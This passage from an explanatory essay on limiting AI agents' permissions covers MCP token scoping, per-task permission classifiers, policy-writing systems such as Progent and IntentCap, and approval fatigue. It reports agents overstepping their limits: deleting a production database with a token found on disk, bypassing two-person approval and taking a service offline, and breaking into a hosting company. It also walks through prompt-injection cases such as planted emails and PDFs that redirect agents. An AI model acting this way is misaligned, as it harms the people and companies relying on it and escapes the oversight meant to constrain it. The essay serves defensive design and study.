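
Railway has since supplied the second. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway restored the data and that deletions through its programming interface now take effect only after 48 hours, so the same token used in the same way would do much less damage today. Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the written rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion itself supports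 his broader conclusion that instructions in a prompt cannot be the only safeguard.

### Where the Model Context Protocol's rules stop

Railway now directs agents to its own MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for workspaces and projects the user selects. An agent connected to this server can still find an old token on disk and call the underlying interface directly, as happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

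The Model Context Protocol has similar gaps. Authorization is optional, and the rules for it cover only servers that clients reach over the web. A tool server on the user's own computer usually communicates with the client through a direct channel, and under the protocol it should take its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to the program. Developers often put long-lived keys there. Many coding agents work with local tools, so the most careful token rules may not apply where the agent has the easiest access to secrets.

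Scope can also widen during a session. When a server refuses a request for lack of scope, the client should ask for a new token that covers everything it has previously requested plus whatever is missing. An agent that reads issues, then fixes code, then edits the project's settings ends up with a token for all three, even if it goes back to only reading issues. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, says the change supports long tasks that need more privileges as they go along. Without it, an agent might lose a permission it still needed and have to interrupt the user again. But the procedure has no step for giving up a scope, so permissions accumulate over the session.

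The client's first request can also be too broad. If the server refuses access without naming a scope, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. Under the rules, that list is meant to include only the scopes needed for basic use, but if a careless developer lists every scope the server supports, the client requests them all.

An MCP server often has to call another service, such as a mail provider. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the server to obtain its own token for that service. It forbids forwarding the token received from the client, although that would be simpler, because the mail provider's logs would show the wrong caller and anyone holding the token could use it directly to bypass the limits that the MCP server is supposed to apply.

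That second token creates its own confused deputy problem. Suppose the MCP server uses one fixed identity with the mail provider for all its clients. When a user first approves access, the mail provider stores a cookie in her browser to avoid asking again. An attacker then registers a client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When she clicks it, the mail provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, because the new client shares the identity she already approved. The resulting authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The MCP server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client separately before contacting the mail provider.

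### Acting for a user

When an agent works for a user, a service has to consider the permissions of both. The user may ask for something that the company running the agent forbids, and, as Surapani and colleagues note, the company may give the agent tools that this particular user is not entitled to use. If U is the set of the user's permissions and A the set the company allows the agent, the safe rule is

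permitted = U ∩ A

For example, a programmer may read and write 25 repositories, while her company allows its issue-sorting agent to read any repository and comment on issues. When the agent works for her, it can read those 25 repositories and comment on their issues. It cannot write code in them because the agent's permissions (A) do not include writing code, and it cannot read the legal department's repositories because the programmer's permissions (U) do not include them.

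The service can apply this rule only if it can tell the agent and the user apart. Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity with a specific scope, but that this is difficult with general-purpose agents because their tasks vary so much. Many organisations therefore let the agent use the user's login. The service then sees only U, and the logs record the agent's actions as the user's.

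This seems to have happened at Amazon in December 2025. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person approval that production changes normally require, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. According to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

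Amazon rejects this account. It blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reproduces an excerpt from the Financial Times story in which the company says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

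The accounts differ mainly about blame. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and Amazon's explanation also depends on the engineer's permissions being too broad. The accounts also differ on the missing approval. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed it, while according to the Financial Times excerpt, the engineers did not require it. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment, but under the intersection rule, a mistake in the engineer's permissions (U) would not have mattered unless the agent's permissions (A) also included deleting production environments. There is little reason to give that permission to an agent fixing bugs.

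The intersection rule also handles the reverse case from the previous section, in which an employee asks the company's agent for everyone's salary. There A includes the personnel database but U does not, so the agent can't run the query for her.

### Token exchange and chains of agents

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) is the standard method for giving a service the identities of both the user and the agent. The agent presents the user's token and its own to the authorization server and asks for a new one. The new token names the user as the person the work is done for and the agent as the current actor. It can also have a smaller scope, a different audience and an earlier expiry time. The alternative, which the standard calls impersonation, produces a token that names only the user.

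If the agent then hands part of the work to a second agent, the worker, the worker exchanges the token again. The new token names the user, the worker as current actor, and, inside the worker's entry, the first agent as an earlier actor. An investigator can read the whole chain from the token, but under the standard, services may consider only the user and the current actor when making access decisions. The standard also leaves it to the authorization server's policy whether each exchange narrows the scope, so an operator who wants U ∩ A, or a scope that shrinks at every step, has to configure the server accordingly.

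Each exchange also requires a call to the authorization server. A macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in *Macaroons* (2014), lets the holder attenuate it without contacting anyone. The issuing server has a secret key K and uses a keyed hash function H. Anyone with the key and a text can compute the result of H, but nobody can work back from the result to the key. The server creates an identifier for the token and computes

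s₀ = H(K, identifier)

It gives the first agent the identifier and s₀. To narrow the token, the first agent adds a condition and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = H(s₀, "repository = website")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

It passes the identifier, the two conditions and s₂ to the worker, but keeps s₀ and s₁. When the worker makes a request, the server recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂ and checks that the request meets both conditions. If the worker deletes "read only", the server computes s₁, which doesn't match s₂. The worker would need s₁ to make the altered token valid, and it cannot derive s₁ from s₂. The worker can add a third condition, such as expiry in five minutes, and pass the even weaker token to another agent.

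This design has drawbacks. A server that checks macaroons in this way needs K, and with K it could also issue them. Newer formats such as Biscuit use public-key signatures, so a server can check tokens without being able to create them. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it unless one of its conditions ties it to a key. Most importantly for agents, someone has to add the conditions. Noyan's argument against relying on language models to weaken their own credentials applies here too. The host program should narrow the token when one agent calls another, because a model that has read a hostile document might pass on s₀.

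Even perfect attenuation limits each token separately. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents can branch and merge. Suppose a worker receives a token for reading a private repository from one agent and a token for posting in a public one from another. If T₁ and T₂ are the permissions in the two tokens, each is smaller than its parent's, but the worker holds

T₁ ∪ T₂

and can now publish private code, although neither of the agents that delegated to it could. Preventing this requires something that keeps track of everything the worker holds. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined authority among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

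### Misuse inside the window, and credentials nobody issued

A token that is narrow, short-lived and bound to a key still permits everything in its scope until it expires. An agent with permission to comment on issues can post a thousand abusive comments in five minutes if the service accepts them that fast. Expiry may not stop it, because clients normally renew tokens automatically. If nobody checks a drifted agent's behaviour at renewal, 288 consecutive five-minute tokens have the same effect as a single token valid for a day.

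An agent may also get hold of credentials that nobody issued to it, as the one at PocketOS did. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before.

For this reason, a list of the tokens a company has issued to an agent can badly understate what the agent can do. PocketOS had not given its agent a token for deleting production volumes, but it had given the agent access to a file that contained one. An accurate estimate has to include every secret in the files, settings and logs the agent can read, with the full scope of each. Removing an old key from those places may reduce the agent's authority more than shortening the life of the token it was meant to use.

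## Working out what a single task needs

A server can issue a token that allows only read access to one repository, but a person or program first has to work out that the task needs no more than that. A programmer could do this by reading each tool's documentation, but she won't do it for every request.

Whatever decides a task's permissions on the user's behalf can over-grant, giving the task a permission it does not need, or under-grant, withholding one it does need. The same permission can be necessary for one request and excessive for another. *SkillScope* (2026) counts an agent's action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it, or if the agent could complete the task without it.

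What a task needs also depends on how the agent goes about it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. The agent can process approved records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, but the task doesn't need the second plan. A system that fits permissions exactly to whatever plan the agent chose would miss this. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for a plan π that is good enough and satisfies

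A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has. The agent would ask for more only if it finds no such plan.

There are three main methods of setting permissions for a task. People can write the rules themselves, a classifier can predict the permissions from the text of the request before work starts, or a language model can propose a policy that an ordinary program then checks and enforces.

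### Rules that people write

Hand-written rules can only be as precise as the permissions they can refer to. Many services offer a single permission for the whole calendar, so a user who wants an agent to add one event must also let it read and delete all the others. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that allows narrower permissions. The calendar's developer arranges its contents as a tree in which years contain months and months contain days. Each permission combines a part of the tree with an action, such as creating events on 15 October 2026.

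When the agent makes a call, the application reports which permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts the ones the user has granted. It allows the call only if nothing is left over. If the agent asks to read 15 and 16 October but has permission only for the 15th, AC4A blocks the call because the 16th is left over. The same permissions apply to agents that work through a web page and might otherwise see everything on the screen.

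AC4A relies on the user to decide what a task needs and grant the permissions from a dashboard. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate it on tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. The system assumes that the user's choices and the developer's description of the calendar are correct. The case studies show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often people would choose the right permissions.

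### Predicting permissions from the request

Noyan's evaluation, published in September 2026, tests whether a classifier can make that choice. Its data come from Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). A language model wrote 600 requests that employees might give to agents at TechCorp, an invented company with six departments. Each request is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Independent expert labels agreed with these almost perfectly (0.967 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Noyan used 500 requests for training and 100 for testing.

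The system grants a permission only if three sources agree:

- The department's envelope, which is the most its agents may be granted unless the company changes its policy, has to include the permission. Noyan calls this the role ceiling.
- The classifier, which reads the request and gives each permission a confidence score, has to be confident enough that the task needs it. In the main comparison, a high-risk permission requires a score of 0.7, a medium-risk one 0.5 and a low-risk one 0.3.
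- A short list of forbidden combinations must not rule it out. For example, an agent that can read an uploaded file loses permission to make web requests, because the file could contain hidden instructions and a web request could carry data out.

The agent has no part in any of this. It does not declare what it needs and cannot communicate with the classifier.

Noyan compared two classifiers. The first, RoBERTa-large, is a language model with 355 million parameters, small by current standards, which Noyan trained on the 500 requests. The second, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which Noyan gave a description of the permissions and six examples. Precision in the table is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged across permission types.

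| Result on 100 test requests | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Requests with at least one over-grant | 23% | 42% |
| Requests with at least one under-grant | 21% | 11% |

RoBERTa-large grants fewer unnecessary permissions than Haiku but leaves more tasks without permissions they need. These rates are rough because the test had only 100 requests. An observed 21% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 30%.

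### How to read the 84.4%

Noyan's headline result measures how much exposure the system removes. Each permission has a weight w of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. There are four high-risk permissions, eight medium-risk and three low-risk, so an agent with all 15 has a total weight of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

If the system grants the set of permissions G for a task, the share of exposure removed is

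1 − (sum of w over G) / 31

The envelope alone removes an average of 27.9% across the test requests. Adding the classifier, with stricter thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, raises this to 84.4%. The rule against forbidden combinations removes nothing more, because the classifier never granted one.

The formula doesn't account for what the task needed, so it counts a wrongly withheld permission as removed exposure, just like a rightly withheld one. Suppose a task only has to read the company wiki, a permission with a weight of 1. A perfect system removes 30/31 of the exposure, or 96.8%, while a system that grants nothing removes 100% and the task fails. In the test, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the envelope added the last 0.2 points by taking away a permission the task needed on two requests.

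The starting point also makes the reduction look larger, because few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions. Compared with an agent that has its department's whole envelope, the classifier removes 78.3% of the remaining weight, which is a better estimate of what per-task permissions add to ordinary roles. The system leaves an average weight of 4.85, of which only 0.53 is over-grants, so most of the authority the agent keeps is needed.

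Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for enforcing the system in a real company. Precision had to be at least 0.90, and fewer than 10% of tasks could be under-granted. No configuration met both conditions. The configuration that produced the 84.4% figure had a precision of 0.915, but the classifier under-granted 21% of requests, and the envelope raised this to 23%. At that rate, if a company gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day, about 230 would stop or need someone to step in.

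Noyan's most useful change was to replace the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases, which raised precision to 0.940 and lowered under-grants to 18%. More training may not help much with the remaining over-grants, because some permissions are too broad. The "read database" permission, which accounted for a quarter of all over-grants, covers both harmless tables and customers' personal details. Separate permissions for each, of the kind AC4A makes possible, would give the classifier more exact targets to predict.

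All the requests were legitimate, so these numbers don't measure how the classifier handles attacks. The same six departments appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs instead of how to read a request. Noyan suggests withholding one department from training to check this.

### A model writes the policy and a program enforces it

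A classifier chooses from a fixed list, while a language model can write more detailed rules, such as allowing email to only one address. But the language model can also make mistakes, or write a bad rule because of something hostile it read.

In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), Tsai and Bagdasarian describe Conseca, a system they built at Google. It protects the model that writes the policy by limiting what that model reads. The model receives the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails or documents. It writes a rule for each operation, with a reason in plain language. An ordinary program then checks every action against the rules.

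Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype on 20 office tasks they had written themselves. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, no changes to anything | 0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

The Conseca evaluation also included a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what her urgent emails requested. A test with one planted message illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well the system resists attack.

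*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes a sound policy model. It adds that a hijacked agent could predict the rules and combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. The second objection applies to any system that checks actions one at a time.

Progent adds a way to change the policy safely during the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

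A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any proposal that would allow a new call needs approval, so a hostile document may lead the model to propose a wider policy but cannot widen the policy unnoticed.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the collection of attacks also used to test AgentCap, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a test with ten kinds of agent. Shi and colleagues report that Progent had little effect on legitimate work, although AgentCap's developers measured lower task completion for Progent than for their own system.

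Shi and colleagues obtained these results with Progent set to approve every expansion, a setting they chose as a worst case. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from how well a model wrote the policies. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to read.

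*Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the model an even smaller role. The model writes a short program for the task, and ordinary code turns it into rules that match exact calls. The rules blocked all 634 calls that did not belong to the task. The paper argues that a mistake by the model will nearly always grant too little access, because a wrong rule would let an attacker's call through only if it matched that call by chance. This argument works for accidental mistakes, but it doesn't cover a model that has correctly followed a corrupted request.

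### One task through IntentCap

A policy can allow the right operation but still let its details come from the wrong document. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a design that controls which source may supply each detail. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one GitHub issue in the org/proj repository.

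IntentCap first labels everything the agent receives according to where it came from. There are four sources of context:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the two files and the repository.
- Workflow instructions, such as a saved procedure for extracting tables, supply the steps.
- The GitHub tool's description supplies the form of the call.
- The PDFs and earlier tool results supply observed values, such as the numbers in the tables.

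A trusted program then takes the selected files, the named destination and any approvals from the user's request, and these set the limit on what the agent may do. Next, a language model proposes a lease, which is a permission that expires automatically, in this case after one use. The lease allows the agent to create one new issue in org/proj. Its repository field includes a pointer to the user's words naming that repository, and the PDFs may contribute only to the issue's body.

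The model's proposal takes effect only if a checker, written in ordinary code, accepts it. The checker confirms that each field came from a source allowed to fill it and that the lease grants no more access than the user's request calls for. Suppose one PDF contains a hidden instruction to create the issue in attacker/repo. The model may propose that repository, but it can't cite any words from the user that name it, so the checker rejects the proposal. The same check catches the mistake if the agent confuses a table heading with a repository name.

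A gateway checks each tool call against the lease before passing it on, and the operating system applies matching limits to files, programs and network connections. The lease ends once the agent has created the issue.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing test collections, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. In a separate test, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. To test whether the four labels matter, the researchers merged them into a single trusted source. IntentCap then accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events (94%) that it should have refused.

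The replay used recorded events, so no attacker was trying to get around the checks. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work attacks on the labelling, the success of complete attacks and the delay that checking adds. Even in their example, a hostile PDF can still put false or abusive text into the body of the issue, the one field it is allowed to influence.

### Three difficult tasks

The access a task needs is sometimes clear only after the agent has started. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in Alice's weekly email. The first policy allows the agent to find that email and nothing else. The instructions are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent now needs to read mail and post messages, and Progent treats this as an expansion of the policy that needs approval.

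One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows the instruction, it proposes permission to send email, which is also an expansion. The solver detects both expansions but cannot determine which is legitimate, so someone or something with authority must decide.

The other designs handle this case less well. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca cannot predict which actions to allow when the instructions are inside an email it treats as untrusted. Noyan's classifier predicts everything from the original request, and tasks whose scope grows over several steps remain a limitation. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access for exploration and handling any further permissions as a separate request. *FAVA* (2026) describes a related approach that adds each new fact to a record of the task and requires a solver to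 authorize the task again before the agent does anything with outside effects. Both approaches limit what the agent can do before the task's needs are known, although even read-only exploration may expose private material.

When a request is vague, there may be no correct set of permissions to find. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, a user asks an agent to find room on her calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes other events to make room. A permission system that interprets the request the same way will allow the deletions.

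A model can also turn a vague request into a policy that is too precise. Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policy, based on a request to answer any urgent work email, allows replies only to company addresses and only if the subject line contains "urgent". An agent under this policy could not answer a customer, or a colleague whose subject line was "Server down". *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a test called FORTIS in which ten leading models often used more privilege than a task required, and did so more often when requests were incomplete or loosely defined. These systems therefore probably perform worse in an ordinary office than in evaluations based on clear requests.

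The most serious case is a request that someone has tampered with. A user may paste a customer's email into her request, or one agent may read a hostile document and then write the task description for another. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access in these cases, because it predicts whatever access the task appears to need from the text.

Suppose an attacker inserts a line into a request for TechCorp's finance agent, asking it to send customer records to an "auditor" at the attacker's address. The classifier would probably grant permission to read the database and send outside email, and the finance department's envelope includes both. One of Noyan's rules forbids this combination, but finance is exempt because its staff write to auditors. All three sources would then allow both permissions, and the agent could send the records.

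The forbidden combinations are a weak second line of defense elsewhere too. Noyan measured their effect if an attacker bypassed the classifier completely. They reduced the weight of three departments' envelopes by 11.5% to 13.6% and left the other three unchanged. In the three affected departments, they also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one of the two permissions in a forbidden combination, so checking for the combination while the agent works should let most of them through, though Noyan has not tested this.

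IntentCap treats pasted text more cautiously. If it cannot determine whether the user wrote something, it does not let that text supply a destination or an approval. The user may then have to type the auditor's address herself, but this small inconvenience prevents someone else's text from supplying it.

### Too much or too little

A designer can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, as Noyan's results at different thresholds show. "Over-granted weight" is the average risk weight of the unnecessary permissions in each request. The thresholds are for high-, medium- and low-risk permissions.

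| Confidence required | RoBERTa-large: over-granted weight; under-grants | Claude Haiku 4.5: over-granted weight; under-grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97; 16% | 2.88; 10% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63; 21% | 1.12; 11% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53; 21% | 0.91; 14% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42; 27% | 0.67; 22% |

The choice of threshold implies a view about costs. Let p be the probability that a task needs a permission, c₁ the expected cost of an over-grant and c₂ the cost of an under-grant. Granting the permission is worthwhile when

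(1 − p) × c₁ < p × c₂, or p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 would imply that an over-grant is four times as bad as an under-grant, which is sensible for reading a customer database. A threshold of 0.4 would imply that it is two-thirds as bad, which is sensible for reading the company wiki. But c₁, the expected harm from an over-grant, depends on how likely the agent is to misuse its access, and a company that sets its thresholds once is assuming that this likelihood will not change.

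Changing how strictly a model grants permissions cannot correct a poor understanding of the task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models both omitted permissions the work needed and granted sensitive ones it did not need. Making such a model stricter would remove some of the unneeded permissions but leave even more tasks unable to finish. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites evidence that models also grant more permissions than needed when they assign work to other agents.

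Counting either kind of mistake requires knowing what the task needed. Noyan relied on labels. *Aletheia* (2026) instead runs a coding task with all the requested permissions, then runs it again from the same starting point with one removed. If the second result passes the same tests, the permission was probably unnecessary. This is more objective than asking an expert, but removing one permission at a time can mislead when either of two permissions would be enough. Each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both would break the task.

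### What per-task permission does against drift

Per-task permissions limit a drifted agent even if nobody notices the drift. An agent permitted only to summarise the issues in one repository cannot delete that repository, however much its goals have changed. This protection can fail if the agent finds another credential, as the one at PocketOS did. Noyan's classifier works from the user's request, so a drifted agent can't argue for more access unless it writes the task descriptions itself.

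An agent can still misuse the permissions its task needs. An agent that has to read customer records to answer a complaint can read them for another purpose, and an agent that chooses suppliers can favour a bad one. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent this kind of harm. Their example is an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer his product among several valid options, even though the agent makes only the calls its task requires.

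A drifted agent may also reach its goal by waiting, since over a month of different tasks it may be able to use nearly everything in its department's envelope. It never has all these permissions at once, so it has to carry information from one task to the next to combine them. Noyan suggests creating a new agent for each task and shutting it down afterwards, which would erase its working memory. But any files it had saved would remain, and if the drift came from a change in the underlying model, every new agent would have it too.

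The component that sets the permissions can also change. Noyan points out that a provider may update a model such as Haiku without telling the company that uses it to classify requests, and the update may shift the model's balance of over-grants and under-grants. RoBERTa-large, running on the company's own machines, stays the same until someone retrains it.

Another approach is to train the agent to use less authority than it has. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 synthetic tasks, penalising it for using more authority than each task required. Successful runs that exceeded that limit fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of all test runs. These figures come from the best of three training attempts. On an outside test that did not mention privilege, the trained model did no better than the original. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks in place. Drift is another reason to keep them, because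 restraint learned in training may also change.

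## Asking for more authority during a task

An agent starts a task with a baseline, the permissions it holds without asking for more. Just-in-time elevation lets it request further permissions during the task if the baseline turns out to be too narrow.

Suppose the programmer's agent may read the issues in her "website" repository, and she asks it to fix a failing build. The agent requests permission to read the code, and later to write it, naming the repository and how long it needs access. If a person or system outside the agent approves, the issuer, a program that creates credentials, supplies a token that expires at the end of the lease, the approved period of access. The agent then returns to its baseline of reading issues and needs new approval to write again. MCP's procedure for adding scope during a session has no step that returns the agent to its baseline.

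Parkinson and colleagues note that access-management products already allow a request from a person or an agent automatically, require approval first, or refuse it, depending on the role or the sensitivity of the resource. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority to the agent, from an approval, which permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. The approval may come from a person, a fixed rule or a second model.

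### How often agents reach for more than they need

Requests for more authority are easier to decide on if agents ask only for what the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related question, whether agents use more privileged tools than they need. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent has six tools that can each complete the task, three ordinary and three with more privilege. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can submit the usual personnel form, or it can write directly to the company database and skip the checks. The ordinary tools sometimes fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

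An agent's choice counted as over-privileged if it used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, the result Parkinson and colleagues cite. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Models chose over-privileged tools more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. General safety training did not reliably reduce these choices. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It sharply reduced harmful behaviour in two small models, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

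These agents already held all six tools, so the benchmark measures which tools they use rather than which they would request. The tools were also simulated, and real tasks seldom offer six interchangeable ways to finish. Still, the effect of failures suggests that agents will often request more authority in bursts, just after something has broken, when the user most wants it fixed.

### When a person decides

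Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, a figure that is the best-known evidence on human approval. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't establish that by itself. Anthropic doesn't report how many users or prompts the figure covers, or over what period. If 93 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. Judging human review requires knowing how many dangerous requests people approve.

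Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

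This is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, though it probably overstates the problem. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The decline over a session may partly reflect who reaches the later prompts, since someone who approves everything quickly will get to the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts with a product of its own.

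People do reject other kinds of request. By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of individual prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. They may have rejected the plans because they disliked the approach, but they must have read at least some of them.

The 113 people without software backgrounds in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also did better than Anthropic's testers. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When they decided on each action separately, about 40% of the overreaching ones went ahead. Frequent bad requests give a person more reason to stay alert than a single one in a long session, and real sessions are probably closer to the second case.

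Reading a permission prompt carefully also helps little if the prompt doesn't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. In a typical prompt, the agent asks to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, but doing so would make little difference with a prompt like this.

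An agent that has read a hostile document may describe its request misleadingly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) therefore ties approval to an action's real effect instead of the agent's description of it. In one design that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials executes only the matching operation. A request can still look harmless if the danger comes from combining it with earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the agent's earlier actions to the new one and shows their combined effect.

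### When a rule decides

Fixed rules can decide some requests without relying on a human reviewer, who may get tired. They might grant an agent read access to any company repository for an hour, refuse all deletions and send everything else to a person. It is hard to write rules that settle enough cases without allowing too much.

In the same study of 113 people, one group wrote rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to them when the action came up. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had approved 133 themselves, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

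These participants saw far fewer prompts but still approved more of the bad ones, which casts doubt on the usual remedy for fatigue, asking people less often. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why participants approved more. Perhaps people who had written their own rules assumed that any prompt they saw had already passed some check.

Programmers tend to err by giving agents too much authority. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node script, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

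A rule also cannot tell whether a new request is legitimate, as Progent's handling of Alice's weekly email showed.

### When a second model decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in response to approval fatigue. In this mode, a second model makes most of the decisions the user used to make. Ordinary rules still let the agent read files and edit those inside its project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier first does a quick check that errs on the side of blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier then reasons about it at length, which clears most false alarms.

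The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't justify its actions to the classifier, and a planted instruction can't reach the classifier through a document. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

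In its launch tests, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

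In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Misjudging consent is a serious weakness, because judging it is the main task in deciding whether to give an agent more authority.

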